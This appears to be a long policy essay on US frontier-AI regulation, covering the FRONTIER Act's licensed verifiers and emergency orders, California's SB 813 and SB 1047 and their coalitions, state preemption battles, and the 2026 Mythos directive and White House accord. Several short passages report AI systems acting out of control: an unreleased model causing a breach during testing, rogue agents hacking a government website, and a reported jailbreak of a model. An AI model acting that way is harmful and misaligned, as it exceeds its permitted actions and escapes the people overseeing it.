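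The Under Secretary must revoke a licence if the verifier misled officials in its plan, departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, lost its independence or failed to keep up with the technology. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence if models the verifier verified turn out not to have had acceptable safeguards. The verifier has a defence if it spotted the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a good reason to document the problems they find.

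The conflict-of-interest rules are less complete. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding sources and check their staff for ties to the industry, but the bill leaves the details to the Under Secretary. For the yearly audits, the bill itself bans financial interests in the other party and fees that depend on the result, as Illinois's law does.

Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes the verifier model, says the bill would create a market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". Verifiers could lose their licences, but the bill makes them immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. The victim must prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and a verifier that followed the rules cannot be found guilty of it. Insurers might refuse to cover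 verifiers without some such protection, and few firms would risk bankruptcy for an assessment fee. The protection also means that victims could not recover damages from a verifier that was merely careless.

### Emergency orders

If a verifier concludes that a model's poor safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, and could also act without a verifier's warning.

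A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would lapse after 45 days at most. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this step if the danger was too imminent. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days. The Secretary would have to justify the order and would then have 30 days to decide. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days, renewable only on fresh findings. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could bring up to ten years in prison.

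These are strong powers with limited court supervision. Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order before a final one replaced it, so a developer could lose a product for 45 days, two and a half times as long as Anthropic's shutdown in June 2026. But the bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer stretch export controls for this purpose unless they gave a different reason.

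The FRONTIER Act's reach also compares well with that of the AI Kill Switch Act, a rival bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the Kill Switch Act covers only systems offered to others and incidents outside structured testing. It would seem to miss the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, because an unreleased model caused the breach during a test. The FRONTIER Act makes any loss of control of a frontier model reportable, even if nobody is hurt, though it does not define "loss of control".

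### Trahan's November revision

Trahan published an outline of a revised bill on November 19, but the legal text was still unpublished a week later, Broadband Breakfast reported. The revision would add corrective orders, assign evaluators to developers, create a new office in the Commerce Department and loosen the bill's override of state law.

Corrective orders would fill the largest gap in the July text. Fathom had welcomed that version but asked for tools for the government to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe was imminent. An order to correct a deficiency is also easier to defend than an order to shut a product down, because it harms the developer less if the official is wrong. The outline alone does not show how much evidence an official would need, or whether a developer could challenge the order in court.

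Assigned evaluators would make it harder for a developer to shop for a lenient verifier. They would also make the scheme less of a market, and verifiers that do not have to win customers would have less reason to be efficient or to invent better methods. The new office responds to a complaint in *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the July bill created the Under Secretary's position in a single line of its definitions, yet gave that official a long list of regulations to write within 180 days.

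### California's voluntary version

California has a law on verifiers, but it does not require anyone to hire one. Governor Newsom signed SB 813, by state Senator Jerry McNerney, on September 9, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to McNerney's office. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organisations and procedures for suspending them. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

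A designated organisation may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. It must remain free of the company's control and report each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. CIO Dive reported that on the same day Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

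SB 813 was originally much closer to a regulatory market. Fathom was the bill's source, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises an early version, under which the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and withdraw certificates from those that fell short. A developer sued over an injury could have cited its certificate, and the court would have presumed it had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

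Lawmakers dropped the certificates and the presumption. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, which is close to how courts already treat industry custom. The change protects victims from lenient certificates, but it also removes developers' main incentive to volunteer.

Demand for these verifiers will have to come from elsewhere. Illinois's audits are one possible source. A California designation could help a developer choose a competent auditor, though Illinois law does not require the designation. Another possible source is the accord that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed with President Trump in September 2026. It is voluntary and calls for internal and external auditors to assess safety, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

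### Paying the person who checks you

Private verifiers raise the same worry as Illinois's auditors, because the developer chooses and pays them. Financial auditing has long had this problem. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while also earning millions of dollars from it as a consultant, and it failed to stop the accounting fraud that led to Enron's collapse in 2001. The next year Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit, required the lead partner on each audit to rotate, and created a public board to inspect audit firms. Companies still pay for their own audits, and the inspectors still find serious faults in many of the audits they examine. Independent supervision has probably made auditors more careful without removing the conflict of interest.

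Better evidence comes from a two-year experiment on pollution control in India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories in the state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, had other engineers repeat some of the measurements and later added a bonus for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories in the group cut their pollution.

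The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot separate the effect of assigning the auditors from that of the repeat measurements. It suggests that private auditing can work if clients do not control who audits them or what the auditor is paid. California's law leaves developers in control of both. So does the FRONTIER Act as introduced, although rules from the Under Secretary could reduce the harm. Trahan's assigned evaluators would bring the Act closer to the reformed system in Gujarat, particularly if a central fund paid them.

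The engineers in Gujarat exposed false reports about factories by measuring the smoke from their chimneys again. A second AI verifier could repeat a test, but it could not directly measure whether a frontier developer's safeguards were adequate.

### Few verifiers and few customers

Few people have the expertise to judge a frontier model, and many of them work for the companies that need judging. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an article in the opinion newsletter amuse on X, compares a shortage of verifiers to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months, so that the shortage would work like a ban on new bridges. The article accepts that the bill's sponsors saw the problem. Only the largest developers would need a verifier, and the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report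 every year on the verifiers' number, capacity and independence.

The bill would also let a verifier subcontract specialised work, such as testing for biological risks, while staying responsible for the result. The duty to retain a verifier would begin one year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for clients. Developers would therefore not have to hire a verifier before one was available, but the duty would never begin if no organisation qualified. If only one qualified, every very large developer would have to hire it.

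A shortage of customers may be the harder problem. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the bill, described its targets as a "handful of companies" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office. If there were six such companies and three verifiers with two clients each, a verifier that upset one client could lose half its income. Competition among verifiers is supposed to produce better methods, but in that market it would mostly give developers more power over them. Requiring audits of all frontier developers, as the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute proposes, would spread verifiers' income across more clients, but would cost smaller companies more.

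### What counts as adequate

Under the FRONTIER Act, safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of both. This principle is clear but hard to apply. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits but could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. A verifier that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% calculates an expected loss of $10 billion and approves. Another that puts it at 10% calculates $100 billion and objects. Both could be competent and honest, and no experiment would show which was right.

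The test also allows more danger as the benefits grow. If the same model were worth $200 billion, it would pass even with a 10% chance of causing the trillion-dollar catastrophe. Many people would reject that tradeoff, especially those who expected to bear the risk without sharing much of the benefit. A verifier would in effect be making a political decision, and its client would have an incentive to supply high estimates of the benefits.

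Fathom responds that the law should state one public goal, let verifiers improve their methods, and remove those whose work proves unreliable. But officials would first have to identify the unreliable verifiers, and the most serious failure may happen only once. Near misses and any checks of findings ordered by the Under Secretary would provide some evidence. Expert panels could also advise on which licences to grant or revoke, but officials would still mostly be comparing one estimate with another.

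### Government review instead

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and has said that third-party audits alone do not meet the moment, according to amuse on X. He co-chairs a House Democratic commission on AI that had already declined to support the broader June draft that the FRONTIER Act grew out of. The commission said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

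Unlike private verifiers, government reviewers would not risk losing clients. They could use classified information about weapons, which few private firms could hold, and voters could punish the politicians who oversee the reviewers. If a judgement about acceptable risk is political, an official can make it more legitimately than a contractor.

Review by a federal agency would also have considerable difficulties. An agency would find it even harder than private verifiers to hire scarce experts, and a backlog would delay every developer because there would be no other reviewer. An administration could approve everything, or delay a company that had offended it. Federal reviewers would also face the same uncertainty about probabilities as private ones.

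The two designs are closer than their supporters sometimes suggest, because the FRONTIER Act already leaves licensing and emergency orders to the government. Congress could keep private verifiers for the routine assessments and have CAISI, which already tests frontier models, repeat some of those assessments without warning. This would borrow the repeat measurements from Gujarat and need far fewer government experts than a review of every model. Such checks would catch a verifier that ran a test badly or misreported the result, but they would not settle a disagreement about how much risk to accept. Congress would still have to decide who makes the final decision when a verifier and an official interpret the same results differently.

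## Who supported and who opposed California's SB 1047

People first had to choose publicly between these remedies in California, where State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Senate passed it 32–1 in May, the Assembly passed an amended version 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the changes 30–9 the next day. Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Favouring AI safety in general had been easy, but people now had to accept or reject a particular text, and many who had previously agreed with one another disagreed about it. "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is," Wiener admitted in Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*.

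### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. Anyone who *fine-tuned* a covered model (trained it further on new data) took on a developer's duties only after spending more than $10 million on computing for the fine-tuning. No model on the market seems to have been large enough to be covered. The most advanced ones had used roughly a tenth of the threshold, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

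The bill aimed to prevent *critical harm*. This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from actions a model took with little human oversight that would be crimes if a person committed them. The definition also covered other harms of similar gravity, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

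Under SB 1047, a developer planning to spend $150 million on computing for a new model had to meet several requirements before training began. It had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down fully, and adopt a written safety protocol precise enough for an outsider to tell whether staff were following it. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model or put it to work internally. It also had to report incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours and have an outside auditor check its compliance every year from 2026.

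SB 1047 did not require official approval in advance. The attorney general could sue, but could collect civil penalties for a developer's safety failures only if a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Our developer would have risked up to $15 million and then $45 million, plus damages, whereas SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million. SB 1047 was milder than SB 53 toward a developer that wrote no protocol but endangered nobody, because that developer would have faced a court order but no fine.

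A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have compared the developer's protocol with those of companies with similar models. As in the tugboat case, industry practice would have been relevant but not conclusive. Developers would also have had to consider guidance from NIST and other standards bodies. So the bill left much of the technical content to engineers, even though it became the symbol of the legal approach.

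### What lawmakers amended away

CalChamber (2024), the state's Chamber of Commerce, reported in April that an early version of the bill required developers to make a "positive safety determination" before training a model. The Chamber pointed out that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. In June, the Assembly committee accepted much of this criticism and removed the exemption that depended on the determination. This made every covered model subject to the safety duties, which the Chamber did not want.

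The larger concessions came on August 15. Calvin listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsoring groups.

| Subject | Earlier version | Version that passed | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Could reach copies outside the developer's control | Only copies the developer controls | June |
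| Duty | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" | August |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, overseen by a nine-member board | August |
| False certification | Perjury | No new crime | August |
| Civil penalties | Possible before any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat | August |
| Audits | From 2028, a certificate required before release | From 2026, a yearly audit but no certificate | By final passage |

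Some changes made the bill stricter. Developers now had to publish redacted protocols and audit reports, which they would previously have sent to the regulator. Overall, though, the bill moved away from supervision in advance and towards lawsuits afterwards.

The amendments changed Anthropic's position. The company had asked for substantial changes, and after Wiener made them, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he added that Anthropic was not certain of this. CalChamber still opposed the bill, and its *Floor Alert* (2024), sent to lawmakers after the August changes, insisted that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair it.

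### The two coalitions

| Group | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell | Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun |
| People trained in law | Lawrence Lessig, Scott Wiener | Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna |
| AI companies and their owners | Elon Musk of xAI; Anthropic, cautiously, after the amendments | OpenAI, Meta |
| Others in the industry | At least 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator |
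| Other groups and public figures | Service workers' union SEIU California, actors' union SAG-AFTRA, more than 120 Hollywood figures | CalChamber, Nancy Pelosi |

The supporters' main argument was that the bill asked for very little. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it the "bare minimum". The professors stressed that it required no licence, imposed no strict liability, and let companies assess their own risks. They wrote that companies could not be trusted to keep voluntary promises when they had such large incentives to break them, and that a sandwich shop faced more regulation than an AI system that could cause a catastrophe. Wiener likewise described the bill as legally requiring tests that companies had already promised to run, LAist reported.

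Li, a Stanford computer scientist often called the "godmother of AI", said the bill was well-meaning but warned in a Fortune op-ed (Li, 2024) of serious unintended consequences for the whole country. According to CalChamber's *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*, she objected especially to the penalties and restrictions on open models, which she thought would hurt the parts of the field already at a disadvantage. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested that the bill would kill open-source AI. Bengio (2024) answered Li in Fortune nine days later with *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*.

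The supporters' usual reply, that the bill exempted models costing less than $100 million, doesn't fully answer Li's point. A university lab would have had no duties, but it might have lost access to a large model that Meta no longer dared to publish. The developer's protocol had to deal with the risks from modifications to a published model, and the Assembly committee had seen how little data a modification can take. OpenAI reported changes in behaviour after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 *tokens*, the word fragments that models process. Leaked figures put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as much.

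Russell, Yu and colleagues (2024) accepted in *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* that the bill might make companies think harder before releasing models. They wrote that this would not be a bad thing, because nobody can take back published weights. Lessig, who co-founded the open-licensing organisation Creative Commons, went further and argued that the bill would make open models safer and therefore more popular.

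CalChamber also objected, much as Ng did, that developers would be "automatically liable" for what others built. This was wrong, because the amended text made a developer liable only if it had failed to take reasonable care and its model had caused or materially enabled the harm. Brookings (2024) listed several similar errors in descriptions of the bill, including about the shutdown rule and who was covered. The Chamber more usefully asked whether it could ever be reasonable to release a model if some chance of a weapons disaster remained. It could, since the bill banned only "unreasonable" risk, but no court had ever said how much risk that allowed.

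Fortune (2024) reported in August that OpenAI wanted AI regulation left to the federal government and warned that companies would leave California. Wiener replied in a press release, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill. Bengio and colleagues responded to the threat to leave by noting that the bill applied to every developer doing business in California, the world's fifth-largest economy, wherever its headquarters were. A company could avoid the bill only by giving up its customers there.

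OpenAI had advocated licensing in 2023. Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, accused the industry's leaders of wanting regulation until someone tried to regulate them. The charge is a little unfair, since a company can consistently want one federal licence and no state rules. But Congress was not going to create one soon, so in practice OpenAI was asking for no binding rules for the time being.

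### What predicted a person's side

Professional training was a poor guide to which side people took. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, but Hinton and Bengio supported the bill and LeCun opposed it. At least five law professors signed the academics' letter alongside computer scientists, a mathematician and two philosophers. Researchers at the University of California and Caltech wrote open letters against the bill. Political party also explains little, because the legislators who wrote the bill were all Democrats, as were Newsom, Pelosi and the other members of Congress who opposed it.

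Among individuals, the best predictor of support for the bill was probably whether they expected AI to become catastrophically dangerous soon. Of its supporters, Hinton and Bengio had signed the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and Russell and Musk had signed that year's call to pause training of the most powerful AI systems. LeCun and Ng, who opposed the bill, thought such fears were greatly exaggerated.

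This explanation works less well for companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also signed the extinction statement, yet OpenAI opposed the bill and DeepMind did not join its supporters. Companies seem to have been influenced more by what they stood to lose. Meta published the weights of its best models, so it had the most to fear from the clauses on modified copies. Venture investors owned stakes in start-ups that built on such models.

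At least 113 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter to Newsom supporting the bill, although many had a financial stake in companies it would have covered and some worked for OpenAI or Meta, which opposed it. They chose to sign, so they don't represent their colleagues, but their support is evidence against the idea that everyone followed their financial interests. Some supporters also had an interest in the bill. Several groups registered in support, such as Redwood Research, worked on the risks that it would have required companies to assess.

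### Critics who wanted a wider idea of safety

Some critics thought the bill dealt with the wrong dangers. If a company's AI unfairly rejected 100,000 job applicants, or a model helped students make sexual images of their classmates, the harm would not normally be serious enough to count as a critical harm under the bill. Li worried that the bill ignored existing problems, according to heise online's *Godmother of AI worries about Californian AI law*. Lofgren also complained that it focused on hypothetical dangers and largely neglected demonstrable ones, such as discrimination and deepfakes.

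SB 1047 was a narrow bill that did not deal with discrimination or privacy. The Assembly committee recommended it in an analysis that reprinted at length the Biden administration's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights," including the passages on both subjects. Two digital-rights groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, registered in June as supporting the bill only if lawmakers amended it.

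The bill's defenders could reply that one statute does not have to cover everything. SB 1047 left other laws in place, and Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the month before the veto. Groups that worked mainly on present injustices, including SEIU California and the Latino Community Foundation, registered their support. The critics were right that the word "safety" in the bill's title covered much less than most people mean by it. That justifies passing additional laws, but it is a weak reason to reject this one unless legislators have the time and political will for only one AI bill.

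### Polls that both camps paid for

| Who paid | Who answered | What the question mentioned | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation | Californians, late August | Safety tests; liability for catastrophe if precautions were lacking | About 70% |
| Center for AI Safety, whose Action Fund sponsored the bill | Californians | Safety tests; the power grid and biological weapons; "reasonable safeguards" | 77% |
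| Economic Security Project, whose California group sponsored the bill | Registered voters across the US | Much the same | 78% |
| CalChamber | Respondents to its own poll | A new agency; fines of tens of millions for small start-ups; jobs leaving the state | 28%, with 46% opposed |

The 50-point gap between the highest and lowest poll results reflects the questions more than public opinion. The Chamber's question was the most misleading. It described "small startup companies" paying "tens of millions of dollars in fines", but a first fine of $20 million was possible only for a model that had cost $200 million in computing. It also described a new regulatory agency, which the August amendments removed.

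The supporters' questions were more accurate but still biased toward the bill. Asking whether a company should test for biological weapons and add "reasonable safeguards" encourages people to say yes, and none of the three questions mentioned any cost or any argument against the bill. At most, the results show that large majorities like the idea of mandatory safety tests, not how many Californians would have backed SB 1047 after hearing Li and Bengio argue about open models. Support in the institute's polls rose from about 59% in July to 70% in late August, but that may reflect changes in wording or sample as much as the amendments.

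### Newsom's veto

In his veto message, Governor Newsom rejected the most common arguments against legislating at all. He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also thought a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing, so he did not accept the main argument of OpenAI and the Chamber, that regulation should be left to the federal government. His remaining objections were to the design of this bill.

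Newsom's strongest objection was that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the largest ones, so regulating only the largest could give the public a false sense of security. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the compute threshold every year, but only the legislature could have lowered the $100 million cost threshold, so a dangerous model that cost less would have escaped the bill however quickly the agency acted. Still, this is a reason to cover more models, and it fits badly with Newsom's other complaint, that the bill might curtail innovation. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener mocked the combination as saying that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far".

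**Newsom objected that the bill ignored how people use AI.** He said it applied strict rules to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether anyone was using the system in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. This is close to Ng's argument for regulating applications. The argument suits medical software better than weapons, because an ordinary chatbot could help a terrorist even if no one had deployed it in a high-risk setting. Russell and colleagues had asked what the "application" would be when a malicious user sets out to do massive damage.

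Newsom objected that the evidence was not ready. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, and pointed to guidance that the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, was still writing. This objection comes closest to opposing any law, since opponents can always ask for more evidence about a disaster that has not happened. Russell and colleagues replied that developers were already testing for severe risks, so the science was good enough to require some testing. Wiener called the claim that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". He was too dismissive, because in 2024 nobody could say reliably which test results should stop a release. But the bill required reasonable care rather than any particular test, and a court could judge that care by the methods available at the time.

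Newsom wanted a framework that could adapt as the technology changed. The bill called for yearly revision of the compute threshold, the auditing rules and the state's guidance, so his objection applies mainly to the fixed cost threshold.

Newsom also began his argument by noting that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies (the Chamber had counted 35), but he did not estimate how much the bill would cost any of them.

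Wiener complained that the governor's office had offered none of these criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill. Fortune (2024) reported that Newsom turned to a group of researchers led by Li, one of the bill's best-known opponents, to propose new guardrails. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), Newsom convened a working group on frontier models after the veto, and Wiener introduced SB 53 the next year.

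## How the sides changed in 2025 and 2026

The fight over SB 1047 was about what California should require of AI developers, but by the spring of 2025 large technology companies were asking Congress to stop every state from regulating AI. House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into President Trump's tax bill. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) described the moratorium as the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other big firms. White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios also supported it.

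The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1, 2025, by 99 votes to 1. Legislators from all 50 states had opposed it, along with 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, at first agreed with Ted Cruz of Texas, who was leading the effort to pass the moratorium, to shorten it to five years and exempt certain state laws. The deal collapsed during the overnight session. Blackburn then joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, and others in an amendment to strike the whole provision.

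The 99-1 margin makes the Senate look more united than it was, because Cruz voted to strike the moratorium once he had lost. Senators were also mostly defending laws that had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Cantwell's examples in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* were robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars, and no state had yet enacted a safety law for frontier developers. The vote is good evidence that both parties disliked a blanket ban on state laws with no federal law to replace them, but weak evidence of support for binding duties on developers.

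### Smaller state laws and an order against them

State lawmakers got their frontier AI laws enacted by requiring less than SB 1047 would have. California's SB 53 left out SB 1047's audits, its shutdown capability and its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about SB 1047, endorsed SB 53. New York's RAISE Act shrank too, and in December 2025 the newsletter Transformer ran the headline "Hochul guts the RAISE Act". Illinois reversed the trend in 2026 by adding audits. In Connecticut, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto a broad AI bill, saying it risked a "fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

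On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which used lawsuits and federal funding to pursue much of what the Senate had refused to enact. The Attorney General had to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The Commerce Department had to publish an evaluation of "onerous" state laws, especially those that made models "alter their truthful outputs" or compelled disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. States with onerous laws would lose access to some federal broadband money. The Senate's version of the moratorium had also used broadband funding to pressure states.

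The administration needed these threats because an executive order cannot override a state statute by itself, as the law firm Manatt explains in *The Coming AI Preemption War*. Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the task force on January 9, 2026. It brought no cases of its own in its first months, partly because the Commerce Department first had to identify the offending laws, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

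### Free speech and interstate commerce

The task force's two main constitutional theories could both apply to safety laws. Under the free-speech theory, a law that forces a company to publish something compels it to speak. Manatt names California's SB 53 and Colorado's AI Act as likely targets of this theory.

A federal appeals court accepted a version of this argument in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). It blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. Requiring safety frameworks might raise the same problem, since a developer that thinks fears of catastrophe are overblown must still publish its thresholds for catastrophic risk. But courts often let governments require companies to disclose facts about their products, and a report that a model escaped its controls is close to that kind of disclosure.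 A challenge to the framework requirement would probably have a better chance than a challenge to incident reporting.

The other theory rests on the *dormant commerce clause*, a limit on the states that courts have inferred from Congress's constitutional power over interstate trade. It forbids states to discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade excessively. A developer can't sensibly train a separate frontier model for each state, so California's requirements affect a product that people use in Ohio.

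The Supreme Court weakened this kind of argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the pork came from other states. SB 53 looks easier to defend than the pork law because it applies equally to local and outside developers and mostly requires them to publish and follow their own documents. *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, on the *Harvard Law Review*'s blog, also says the order conflicts with how the doctrine has evolved.

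Both theories first came to court in a challenge to a law on discrimination by AI systems, not catastrophic risk. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, Colorado's AI act, on April 9, 2026. xAI made both arguments and added that the act was vague and violated equal protection, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The Justice Department moved to join the case two weeks later. Its complaint relied on equal protection, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg reported, so it did not test either of the main theories.

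On April 27 a federal magistrate judge temporarily barred Colorado from enforcing the act, which had not yet taken effect. Such an order applies while a case proceeds and does not decide whether a law is constitutional. xAI was also challenging a California law on disclosing training data, and that case had reached the Ninth Circuit appeals court. The California case may matter more for SB 53, because the Ninth Circuit's rulings bind federal trial courts in California and the dispute is also about compelled disclosure.

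xAI's lawsuits put Musk on the opposite side from many of his allies from 2024, when he supported SB 1047. He could consistently support rules about catastrophe while opposing rules about discrimination or training data. But if xAI wins on free speech grounds, the ruling could also weaken the disclosure laws that replaced SB 1047.

### Mythos and the June directive

The White House's March 2026 proposals gave no federal official any power over frontier models. A few weeks later, Mythos's skill at hacking made that gap a practical problem. The order Trump signed on June 2 still made government testing voluntary and disclaimed mandatory licensing, so on paper the administration's position had hardly changed.

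The directive of June 12 was much harder to reconcile with that position. The government gave Anthropic no specific explanation of its security concern. According to Malay Mail's *US bans foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), Anthropic understood that officials believed they had learned of a way to *jailbreak* Fable 5, meaning to get past its safeguards. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reported that the ban covered all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic.

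Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they needed ways to check their users' nationality. Such checks might have let a developer keep serving its American customers in June, which Anthropic could not do.

The Commerce Department terminated the directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. Because the department withdrew it voluntarily, no court ruled on whether officials could use export law this way. Fable 5 became widely available again, but Newsday reported that Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to select US organisations that the federal government had approved. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Less than a month after disavowing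 licensing, the administration was in effect choosing who could use some of the strongest American models.

Mythos probably explains why officials began to intervene, but it doesn't fully explain why politicians began to support safeguards in public. Over the summer, rogue OpenAI agents also carried out several high-profile hacks, including one against an Australian government website, and former employees of AI companies publicly warned of extinction. In a Quinnipiac University poll, more than seven in ten voters said they preferred candidates who backed stricter guardrails. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* describes all of this as the background to Trump's change of tone. Trump had earlier dismissed doomsday fears as "a hoax".

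### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Each company was to adopt "robust internal controls", hire an "independent external auditor" to check that the controls worked, and give the auditor's reports to a committee of its board, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

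The accord's new feature was the outside auditor. Administration officials had distrusted the groups best able to examine frontier models because many had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by calculating expected benefits. Its supporters often favour slowing AI. Sacks, who attended the signing, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". The accord therefore changed the administration's view of how to check developers, but a developer that failed the check would still face no legal penalty. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set best practices, which would make them something like a private standards body with no public members. They left room for a law by agreeing that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

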